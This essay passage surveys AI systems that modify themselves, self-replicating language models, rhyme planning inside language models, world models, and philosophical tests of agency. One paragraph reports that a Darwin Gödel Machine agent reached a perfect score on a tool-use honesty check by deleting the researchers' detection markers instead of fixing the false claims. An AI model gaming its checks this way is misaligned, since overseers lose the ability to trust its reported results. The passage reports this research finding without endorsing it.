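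Even where these methods succeed, people decide when to train the model, what data to use, and which old abilities to test afterwards, whereas a child who burns a finger learns from it without anyone arranging it.

### Models that write their lessons, and agents that rewrite their code

Several groups have tried to let the system make some of these decisions itself. In 1950, Turing wrote that in the near future a machine might help write its own programs and improve them by observing the results of its behaviour.

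In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes notes on some of its implications. The researchers' software trains the model on these notes, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The researchers taught the model to write more useful notes by trying several versions and rewarding the ones that led to better answers. The model answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47 per cent after training on its own improved notes, slightly more than after training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1.

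SEAL does change its own weights, and the change lasts after the passage is gone. But the training procedure stayed fixed, and the score depended on questions and answers that people had written. The old problem of forgetting also returned, with the model gradually losing earlier passages as it studied new ones.

Google researchers built learning into the network itself. In Titans, which Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni introduced at the end of 2024, a small network serves as a memory and goes on changing its weights while the system reads. Leaving out a term that carries over the effect of recent surprises, its rule is:

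new m = (1 − f)·m − s·g

Here m is a weight in the memory, g is the gradient of the error the memory makes in recalling what the system has just read, s is the step size, and f is the fraction of the old value to forget. Surprising text produces a large error and so a large change. The main network's weights don't change in use, and neither does how the system sets s and f. Nobody has to mark the memory's recall, because it is compared with the text itself, but the researchers chose accurate recall as the aim. Titans could handle texts of more than 2 million fragments. However, the memory starts again for each new text, so it is more like a better context than a lifetime of learning.

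Nested learning, a related design published by Behrouz and colleagues in 2025, treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Parts that change quickly handle the current text, while slower parts retain useful information for longer. In models with 1.3 billion weights, their system, Hope, averaged about 57 per cent on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with about 52 per cent for a standard design. But Titans had also scored almost 57 per cent, and tests of general ability don't measure whether a model can keep learning for months.

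Another approach changes the software around the model and leaves its weights alone. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues tried this in 2025 with the Darwin Gödel Machine. It begins with a simple coding agent, which reads its own program and the records of its failures, then proposes and makes a change. The new version attempts a set of real programming problems. Versions that still work go into an archive, and any of them may become the starting point for another, because a change that looks useless may lead to something better later.

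Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on one set of problems, SWE-bench, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on another, Polyglot. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to produce several solutions and choose among them. The language model inside the agent, the archive's rules and the problems used for scoring stayed the same.

In a separate test, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims, without fixing the problem itself. Unlike the violinist who comes to judge her days by her students' playing, the agent was still following the researchers' score, but satisfied it in a way they did not want.

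### Language models that reproduce

In all these systems, people chose a task and scored the results. Hintze (2026) asked in *Self-Replicating Language Models* whether a language model could evolve by natural selection instead. A model that copies its own file produces identical descendants, so they can't evolve. Hintze therefore used a "genome", a text that serves both as a program and as training data.

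A software environment called the box runs the genome, which builds a small language model and trains it to reproduce the genome's text. The box then gives the new model the prompt "Let there be life!", and the model writes a genome for its offspring. The model chooses each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

The first working genome was 1,791 characters long and produced a model with about 1.2 million weights. In three successive generations, 14 to 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest failed, because nearly any mistake in a short program breaks it. When Hintze added comments, which the computer copies but doesn't run, some mutations survived and later generations inherited them.

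To see whether selection could improve such a model, Hintze started with one that copied itself exactly only about 5.5 per cent of the time. A hundred models lived at a time, each with an allowance of 40 trillion calculations. Building the first model used 15.6 trillion of them and each offspring used another trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. Each new generation was a random sample of all the offspring. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of a typical model's offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for this, each of which disabled two instructions by deleting a line break. One made the network slightly larger, and the other raised its learning rate.

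Turing had compared designing a learning machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. In this population, nobody judged the models, and those that left more working descendants became more common, as among bacteria. Hintze still set the resource allowance and how much of it each operation used, and these settings strongly affect the outcome. An earlier version favoured models that took few resources to build, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained its network took over, but none of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

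In another experiment, the genome also carried a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze selected the lineage by its score and added code that varied mainly the controller rather than the copying machinery. The score rose from 47.5 per cent to 100 per cent after 107 steps, but the same search without a language model was about as fast. Content that did not affect selection decayed. A different lineage carried a hundred general-knowledge questions with their answers, and after 300 steps it could answer only 84 of them.

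Natural selection can also stop evolution in such systems. Hintze tried using the weights as the genome, with a line of code that altered them slightly whenever a model copied itself. Most alterations were harmful, so models that made fewer had more surviving offspring. In 12 populations, a variant that had turned this line into a comment took over. From then on, every copy was exact, and nothing could change. Organisms can't stop evolving this way, because no cell copies its DNA without errors.

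Full-sized language models are a long way from reproducing like this. In Hintze's closest attempt, Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model, generated text to train a new network. The new network learned to copy the genome almost perfectly. But after training on 2 billion fragments of text, which took about two days on a rented chip, its advantage over guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's.

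These replicators change over generations, but none of them changes its own weights once the box has built it. A lineage can die out, so it has something to lose, but each individual model disappears after one generation whether it succeeds or not. The models also depend on the box for running, training and sampling. Hintze compares this dependence to a virus's dependence on its host, and points out that no organism makes everything it needs. That is a fair answer to the objection that the models don't really reproduce, but it doesn't give them the kind of stake a cell has, because a cell can act to postpone its own death.

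### AI systems that help to build their successors

Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's language models, wrote the genomes for the main experiments and the code around them, and ran every experiment. Hintze gave instructions and checked the results. AI companies use their models in a similar way to develop the next ones, so a model can help produce a better one even though its own weights stay fixed.

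Handing part of a company's research to a model can speed up the whole by only a limited amount. If a model did a quarter of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 75 per cent as long, so research would be about 1.33 times as fast. In practice, the model's share would take time too, and a shortage of computing power or good ideas could hold up the rest.

Whether such help could become self-sustaining depends on how much further progress each improvement causes. Turing illustrated the general idea with an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Suppose one unit of progress in AI speeds up research enough to produce another 0.6 units, those produce 0.36, and so on. The total is 2.5 units, but the process fades unless people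 keep adding progress of their own. If each unit produced 1.2 more, progress would keep growing without them for as long as that ratio lasted.

It is debatable whether this counts as a system changing itself. A Claude model that helps with Anthropic's research is not improved by that work, since the improvements go into a different set of weights. One could reply that evolution works this way too. We say that *E. coli* evolved to prepare for maltose, although no single bacterium did. Perhaps the series of Claude models adapts, rather than any single model in it.

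But a bacterial lineage continues because its members reproduce. There would be no further Claude if Anthropic closed, whereas Anthropic's staff could still train a successor if Claude became unavailable, as they did before the company's models were much help. The company also chooses what each model should be good at, pays for the computers, and loses money if a model fails. It replaces its staff and equipment and plans for events years ahead. In these respects the company is more like an organism than the model is, and for now it makes more sense to say that the company is changing itself, partly by using Claude.

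That could change without any new kind of machine. If models chose the research goals, arranged their own training and earned the money for it, the decisions of people in the company would explain less and less of what happened. Samuel could still point out that somebody had once given the first model its aims. But parents and teachers also give children their aims, and after enough years we stop attributing what the children do to their parents.

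## Systems that plan a rhyme or learn a model of their world

Basic training rewards a language model only for predicting the next fragment of text. Soto-Astorga and Letelier concluded that such a model contains nothing that runs ahead of events in the world, though examining its internal workings could prove them wrong. Researchers have since examined language models this way and found that some prepare for words they have not yet reached.

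### Computing now what a later word will need

When a model predicts the tenth word of a sentence, attention lets it use results it computed at the first nine. If the prediction is wrong, training adjusts the weights partly to make those earlier results more useful for predicting the tenth word. Training a network to predict the next word can therefore teach it to compute something at the third word that helps only at the tenth.

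Early signs of a later word don't prove that a model planned for it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something that is useless now because it will help later, as a cook might soak beans for tomorrow while making tonight's salad. In the other explanation, called breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the present word happens to help with later ones too, as leftover chicken might turn out to be good for soup.

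To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" networks, in which errors at later words could not adjust what the network did at earlier ones. A myopic network can still use information computed at earlier positions, but it cannot learn to compute anything there specifically for later words. A normal network's advantage over a myopic one measures the benefit of pre-caching.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which a network read a series of random numbers and usually had only to repeat the latest one. Occasionally it had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. That is hard to do all at once, so it helps to apply the function to each number as it arrives. Normally trained networks learned to do this even when the sum was required only 1 per cent of the time, so about 90 per cent of the values they prepared were never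 used. The myopic networks did little better than a program that always answers zero.

The result was different for ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights. On average, the normal version gave the actual next fragment about 13 per cent more probability than the myopic one. But the myopic version gave it about seven times as much probability as a network that could not use earlier words, so most of their benefit came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, with up to 2.8 billion weights.

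### A rabbit at the end of the line

Rhyme is a good test of planning because a poet who doesn't think of the rhyme until the last word may find that nothing fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes a couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

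The numbers inside a network are hard to interpret because each one plays a part in many unrelated concepts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, and those had activated the features for both words. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit.

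A feature can be active without affecting anything, so the researchers intervened in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, the ending changed only if they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases, often rewriting the whole line to fit. A line about moonlight that had ended in "peaceful night" became one about a green meadow.

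These experiments show that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model sometimes doesn't plan ahead or because the second network failed to detect some of its plans. They estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are ones where it worked.

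Still, this model does represent text it has not yet written. Soto-Astorga and Letelier could reply that the future event is in the model's own text, not in the world, and that "rabbit" is more like an intention than a forecast. But Rosen's definition allows a system's predictive model to be of the system itself. And a speaker who intends to end with a joke also expects to tell it, which is why she builds up to it.

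### The search for plans in other models

Other researchers have tried to define what counts as a plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that the model represent a later word early and that this representation influence every word before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information that an observer can read in the model and information that the model uses. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers replace its internal state at some point with the state from a poem that has a different rhyme, then check whether the new line takes that rhyme.

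*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, applied similar tests to Qwen-3, a family of models whose weights are public. In the versions with 8 and 14 billion weights, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme at the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen then gave an unaltered model the words that an altered model had written before the new rhyme, and had it finish the line. If the altered model had chosen those words to suit the new rhyme, the unaltered model should have used that rhyme too. Instead it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, though Hanna and Ameisen warn that their choice of examples inflates this figure. So these models represented the rhyme before reaching it, but it only weakly influenced the words leading up to it.

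*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) could not reproduce Anthropic's result in other open models, where changing the internal state at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The paper also notes that nobody outside Anthropic can fully check the original finding, because both the model and the 30 million features are private. The failed replication doesn't contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who intervened at the last word of the first line, not at the line break. Perhaps smaller models carry forward only a sound and choose the word when it is due, while larger ones choose the word first, but no one has yet tested this on enough models to be sure.

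How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that networks trained on an artificial grammar mainly held information about the next few fragments, while networks trained to find a long path held much more about later steps. In the path task, a first step chosen without knowing the rest is often wrong. These results agree with Wu and colleagues' findings on their artificial task.

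### Choosing an action by running a model forward

A language model can produce the rhyme it planned by writing it, but to anticipate events it doesn't control, a system needs to predict how its surroundings will respond. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. The most useful meaning here is the narrow one from reinforcement learning, where a world model predicts what will happen next if the system takes a certain action.

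For example, a robot is approaching its charger and can either speed up or brake. It has to arrive at no more than 1 centimetre per step. First it encodes its camera picture, which contains thousands of numbers, as just two: it is 3 centimetres away and moving at 1 centimetre per step. Its world model has learned that speeding up adds 1 to the speed, that braking subtracts 1 down to a minimum of zero, and that the distance then shrinks by the new speed. The robot uses the model to imagine every possible pair of actions:

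| Actions | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| speed up, speed up | 1 cm away, speed 2 | hits the charger at speed 3 |
| speed up, brake | 1 cm away, speed 2 | reaches the charger at speed 1 |
| brake, speed up | 3 cm away, speed 0 | 2 cm away, speed 1 |
| brake, brake | 3 cm away, speed 0 | 3 cm away, speed 0 |

The second pair is best, so the robot speeds up and then looks again. If its wheels have slipped and it is still 1.5 centimetres away instead of 1, it plans again from its real position and can use the half-centimetre error to correct the model.

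DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, uses its world model differently. The model predicts about 15 steps of what might follow from a remembered moment, and the part of the program that chooses actions practises on these imagined events. With the same settings, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, including video games and the control of simulated robots. In Minecraft, a game about digging and building, it became the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a planned series of lessons. This took up to 100 million steps of play, or about 58 days of game time. The researchers rewarded it for each of 12 stages on the way to a diamond and made blocks easier to break.

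While playing, however, DreamerV3 chooses actions using what it learned earlier from practice with its predictions. It doesn't compare possible futures as it plays, just as an experienced driver brakes for a bend without picturing a crash.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, does compare the predicted results of different movements before making one. It was first trained on more than a million hours of internet video, learning to predict missing parts of each scene in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable detail. It then learned how a robot arm's commands change what the camera sees from 62 hours of recordings. To reach a goal shown in a picture, it predicts the results of many possible movements and picks the one whose result is most like the goal. The arm makes that movement, and the system repeats the process with a new camera image. This took about 16 seconds per movement.

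Meta tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training recordings. When people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. When the task was only to grasp the box, it succeeded in 25 per cent. It was also sensitive to the camera's position, so the researchers tried several until they found one that worked. In 2026, an improved version, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points.

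Of these systems, V-JEPA 2's robot fits Rosen's definition most clearly, because its model's predictions determine how it moves. The model learned mostly from video, with a small amount of recorded robot movement added. Its weights stay fixed during a task, while the arm's position and the plan change. A person sets the goal with a picture, and the robot loses nothing if it drops the cup.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes newer systems, called "world-action models", in which predicting what will happen and deciding what to do are less separate. A team led by Nvidia presented one of these, DreamZero, in February 2026. It generates a video of the next few moments together with the movements that would bring them about. In Nvidia's own tests, it did more than twice as well on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places as robot controllers that don't predict video.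 But if the predicted video is wrong, the robot's movements are likely to be wrong too.

### Does good control require a model?

These engineers gave their systems a world model on purpose. Some theorists have argued that any system that controls its surroundings well must have one, even if nobody built it in. If they are right, it would be hard to build a capable machine that doesn't anticipate in Rosen's sense.

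Conant and Ashby (1970) made the first well-known attempt at a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They noted that animals often regulate themselves before anything goes wrong. If icy air blows past a cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because the cow's skin has detected the cold. Regulation that responds only after an error, like that of a simple thermostat, can never be perfect.

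In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator responds to each state of another system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. The best regulator keeps the outcomes as uniform as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes answers the same state with a response that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes with one that leads to outcome 2. It is not among the best, because it could make the outcomes more uniform by always choosing the response that leads to whichever outcome is already more common. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response to the same state, and they call this fixed correspondence a "model" of the system.

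That is a very weak sense of "model". A brick that holds a door open responds in the same way to every gust of wind, so if nothing else would do better, the brick counts as a model of the wind. Thobani (2024) objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition covers systems that use no internal model at all. In the 2021 essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth writes that Conant and Ashby's paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Conant and Ashby themselves pointed out that a needlessly complicated regulator may do as well as a simpler one without being a model even in their sense.

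In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a different version. If a system keeps itself or its surroundings within certain limits, an observer can always interpret its internal states as beliefs about the surroundings that change sensibly with new information. This holds even if the system regulates only something internal, as an organism does with its body temperature. But the beliefs may be trivial. The simple thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 could count as believing that the room is between those temperatures, whether its switch is on or off. Virgo and colleagues also emphasize that the observer chooses the interpretation, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a system really has a model.

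Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result by using a more demanding definition of competence. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that each can be reached from every other, and that the chances of moving between them never change. The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions. For any goal with up to n stages, it succeeds at least a certain fraction as often as a perfect agent would. They show that the agent's choices alone are enough to work out the chance that any action will lead to any state.

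In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with a probability of 0.7, and we want to discover this number by watching the agent. The agent must press the lever ten times, and it can bet that the door will open at most r times or more than r times. Its actions show which bet it chose. When r is 6, a perfect agent bets on "more than 6", which has a probability of 0.65. When r is 7, it bets on "at most 7", which has a probability of 0.62. Because it switches bets between 6 and 7, we can infer that the door's probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With more presses, the range becomes narrower.

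Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues calculated how large the error can be:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability, n is the largest number of stages in a goal, and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with a perfect agent. If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the error is at most 0.14 for goals of up to 51 stages and 0.014 for goals of up to 5,001. So an agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if it can pursue goals with enough stages, though an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain one.

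They tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the probabilities with a small average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

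The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the goals in the proof require the agent to bet on how often an action will work, and an agent that bets well must contain information about the odds. The result still counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

But an agent can contain a model without using it. If an enormous table listed the right action for every situation and goal, one could work out the lever's odds from it without the table making any predictions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent plans with its model. Rosen's definition of anticipation requires a system to change because of its predictions, so the theorem alone can't show that a competent agent anticipates.

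### Good predictions of orbits without gravity

If competence at many goals requires a model of the world, one might expect very accurate prediction to require one too. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained why, with a law that gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

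F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

G is a constant. The law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses say nothing about, such as how a falling apple moves.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, they trained it a little further to predict forces, giving it the correct answer for only 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable way should have learned this quickly, but its force predictions were poor.

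They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that would fit its answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of systems. All five were nonsense, and in three the force didn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison program the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Networks trained on records of the board game Othello nearly always proposed legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reproduce the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while still getting the set of legal moves exactly right. The network seems to have learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

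*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the original network had not learned gravity, and argues that a network's built-in tendencies guide which kind of model it learns. The paper also rules out a lack of data, since the original network had trained on 20 billion fragments. A network given a whole orbit can continue the curve, as Kepler could. One given only the last few positions has to work out how the planet's motion is changing, which is closer to what Newton did.

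These results are consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which is about agents that can achieve many different goals. The orbit network had one task and never acted. It may still be able to anticipate, just as an astronomer who knew only Kepler's ellipses could point a telescope at where Mars would be tomorrow. But a model of this kind is likely to fail if the conditions change, for instance if the sun were twice as heavy.

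### What watching leaves out

Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues think this kind of weakness comes from learning without acting. In *Generating meaning* (2024), they argue that generative AI systems learn their models passively, while an organism's model has to predict and control what the organism will sense as a result of its own actions. The organism constantly tests its model by intervening in the world, which they consider essential for genuine understanding.

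Their argument draws on active inference, a theory that treats perception, learning and action as ways of making predictions and sensations agree. If the two differ, an organism can change its prediction or change the world. A man who expects to be warm but feels cold may conclude that the weather has turned colder, or put on a coat to make his expectation come true. On this theory, the most important predictions are about the body's condition, because an animal that fails to keep them true will die.

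Acting teaches things that watching cannot. A barometer falls before a storm, so someone who only watches could think the falling needle causes the rain. They would soon learn that it doesn't if they pushed the needle down by hand.

However, a language model's training text includes many reports of what happened when people intervened, including experiments of this kind. A system can also learn useful control from recordings alone. In 2025, Hafner and colleagues introduced Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, practised only inside its own world model, and then found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of its attempts at the real game. Its passive training therefore severely limited its success but did not prevent it.

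The description of AI as passive is also out of date for many systems people now use. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message, and changes the program. In ARC Prize's games, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the grid, which is the kind of test Pezzulo and colleagues have in mind. Developers train models by letting them act in software environments and rewarding the results, so the consequences of a model's actions shape its weights as well as its context.

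This answers the part of the objection about testing a model by acting on the world, but not the part about staying alive. Pezzulo and colleagues hold that an organism's predictions are grounded in the interactions that keep it alive. A coding agent that makes a wrong prediction gets an error message, whereas a person with diabetes who misjudges how much insulin she needs may lose consciousness.

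### Models that predict themselves

A system can meet Rosen's definition with only a model of its environment. But a system that chooses its own actions usually also needs information about itself. The robot approaching its charger, for example, needs an estimate of how well it can brake. The robots that learned models of their own bodies after damage clearly meet this stronger requirement, but the evidence for language models is mixed.

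In 2024, Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter, without first writing the answer. Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time after training on the same records of that behaviour. So Llama could use some information about itself that GPT-4o did not learn from those records. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a longer story.

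At the end of 2025, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut reported on whether models can predict their own failures. Every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of completing a task, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. On long tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they went on, instead of adjusting for their difficulties. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their own success, although newer Claude models were.

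Models can also be wrong about how they reach an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features approximated the total as near 92, another computed that it must end in 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it gave an explanation it had learned separately, the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

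People make similar mistakes. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason. In any case, Rosen's definition doesn't require a system to describe its model or even to have an accurate one. *E. coli* can't describe anything, and its preparation for maltose is wrong whenever the maltose doesn't come.

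Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system requires that the system's own predictions change what it does now. V-JEPA 2's robot meets this requirement by using a model of its surroundings and of how its arm affects them. Claude probably meets it too when it plans a rhyme, if the ending it expects for a line counts as a prediction about itself. Rosen thought that organisms also had a complexity that no program could capture, but he didn't include that condition in the definition.

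## Whether these differences bear on agency and understanding

V-JEPA 2's robot and Claude may anticipate in Rosen's sense, but neither keeps itself in existence or has anything to lose if its predictions are wrong. Some theorists conclude from differences like these that AI systems are not agents and do not understand anything.

A system's failure to maintain itself rules out agency only if agency requires goals that come from self-maintenance, and it rules out understanding only if words and models can mean nothing to a system with nothing at stake. One can accept either premise without the other. Someone might deny that a chess program is an agent, because people gave it the aim of winning, and still grant that it understands the position on the board. A bacterium swimming towards sugar may be an agent, though hardly anyone would say that it understands sugar.

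### Goals, matter and small worlds

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that "AI agent" is a mistaken term and that "algorithm" would do. In his sense of "agent", every organism is one because it works to stay alive without being told to. He says a program's goals always come from outside, even when its task is as general as finding correlations in a vast body of text to complete phrases. In his view, a program acts only on behalf of a person or an organisation.

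But an agent can act on somebody else's behalf. A lawyer acts for her client and chooses the arguments herself. Jaeger could answer that she took the case for her own reasons, such as earning a living, and that a program has none. His argument therefore depends on whether every agent's goals must ultimately serve its own survival. He admits that some organisms sacrifice themselves, and explains most such cases by the benefit to their offspring or relatives. In those cases, natural selection supplied the goal, as it did for the spawning salmon, and it is less clear why training could not supply one too.

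Jaeger also argues from the way computers separate software from matter. Engineers design them so that one machine can run many programs, and anyone can store a program, delete it and reload it without affecting how well it works. A cell has no such separation. Its DNA encodes the enzymes that read DNA, and those enzymes fold into their working shapes only under conditions that the whole cell maintains. A cell therefore makes its own means of sensing and acting, while a robot's program depends on sensors and motors that people supplied.

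This is true, but people also act through devices that others have made. A man with an artificial hand picks up a cup himself, even though engineers designed the connection between his nerves and the hand's motors. Jaeger would presumably say that the man remains an agent because the rest of him is alive, so the argument again depends on self-maintenance.

His remaining reason is that algorithms are confined to a small world in which every problem is already well defined. This has become harder to defend. He listed seven abilities that general intelligence requires, and argued that only reasoning, problem solving and learning could be properly formalised. The others include dealing with ill-defined situations, creating new representations of what one has learned, and setting one's own goals. GPT-6 Astra did some of the first two when it worked out the aims of unfamiliar games and invented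 a notation for their mechanisms, but it did not set its own goals.

### Whether an agent has to be alive

In 2024, Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros reached a similar verdict on language models, which they compared to a library that talks. They argued that an agent must be a product of its own activity, set its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A language model's activity doesn't produce or sustain the model, and people set its norms. It does nothing until somebody prompts it, although software that keeps a model running for hours weakens this last point.

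They nevertheless thought that language models transform human agency. Unlike a hammer, which helps a carpenter do what she has already decided to do, a language model can take part in the deciding. For example, it can complete a half-written sentence, and the writer can accept the ending as what he meant to say. It can then be hard to tell where the intention came from, even if the writer is the only agent involved.

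Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a less demanding standard in a 2023 report on consciousness in AI. They argued that a system has a basic kind of agency if it learns to pursue a goal from the results of its own outputs. A network that learns to label photographs doesn't qualify, because its answers don't affect which photograph comes next. A program that learns a game by trial and reward does qualify, because its moves affect what happens next and it learns to favour those that lead to reward. By this standard, DreamerV3 is an agent, and so is a language model that developers trained by rewarding the results of its actions.

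Jaeger treats a single *E. coli* cell that prepares for maltose as a model case of an agent. But the cell inherited this response rather than learning it from its results, so the argument from learning gives no reason to call it an agent. DreamerV3 is an agent by the learning standard, but only an algorithm by Jaeger's. Both standards are useful. When a system has learned from results, its goal is a good guide to what it will do, because it will tend to find new ways of reaching that goal. Jaeger's standard identifies systems that maintain themselves, which gives a reason why reaching a goal might matter to them.

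### Four conditions and how to test them

López-Díaz and Gershenson think that people often use the word "agency" for several different things. They distinguish four conditions:

- Autonomy: the system regenerates the structures that keep it going, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
- Goal-directedness: its organisation steers it towards conditions in which it can continue to exist.
- Agency: it changes its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, by means of an internal structure that it produces and revises itself.
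- Open-endedness: it can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success.

López-Díaz and Gershenson don't regard these capacities as stages that every system must go through in order. For example, chemists have made tiny polymer compartments that grow and reproduce, although nothing suggests that they act on expectations. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat these compartments as something like a negative control, so a high score for them on a test of agency would be a reason to change the test.

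To test for autonomy, a researcher interrupts a structure that the system depends on and watches whether the system restores it without her help. López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose a score based on "interpreters", the parts that turn a signal into an effect, as a receptor does in a cell:

score = (weight of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains) / (weight of all its interpreters)

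An interpreter's weight is its importance to the system's survival. If a system has three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and somebody else has to maintain the most important one, the score is (3 + 2)/10, or 0.5.

The test for agency has two parts. Suppose a researcher suspects that some internal variable works as a forecast. She first checks whether knowing it helps her predict how well the system will fare. She then disrupts it and checks whether the system becomes worse at preserving itself than a system with a similar amount of unrelated damage. The variable has to pass both parts, because a warning light might help her predict trouble without affecting the system, and a power supply affects the whole system without predicting anything.

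In the test for open-endedness, a new ability counts only if it was absent before, appears reliably, depends on lasting changes inside the system, and helps the system remain viable. López-Díaz and Gershenson call all these measures preliminary and want researchers to report them as a profile instead of combining them into one number.

### GPT-6 Astra in the maze

We can apply these conditions to GPT-6 Astra as it played ARC Prize's maze game with the moving patrols. Astra lacked autonomy. People built its computers, supplied the power and maintained the harness, and Astra could not have replaced any of these. It did write some interpreters, such as the program that modelled the patrols, but the score for interpreters can't be calculated. The weights measure importance for survival, and nothing Astra sensed or did in the maze affected whether it survived, so every weight is zero and the formula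 divides by zero. We could weight the interpreters by their importance for winning instead, but the score would then measure something else.

Astra did not meet the condition for goal-directedness either. It kept adjusting its play to win, but that goal came from its prompt, and López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a system whose goal is assigned from outside fails this condition.

Astra came closest to meeting the condition for agency. It wrote the patrol program itself, checked the program's predictions against what happened on the grid, and used the program to plan its moves. A researcher could apply the two-part test by deleting this program mid-game and comparing the result with games in which she deleted an unused file of the same length.

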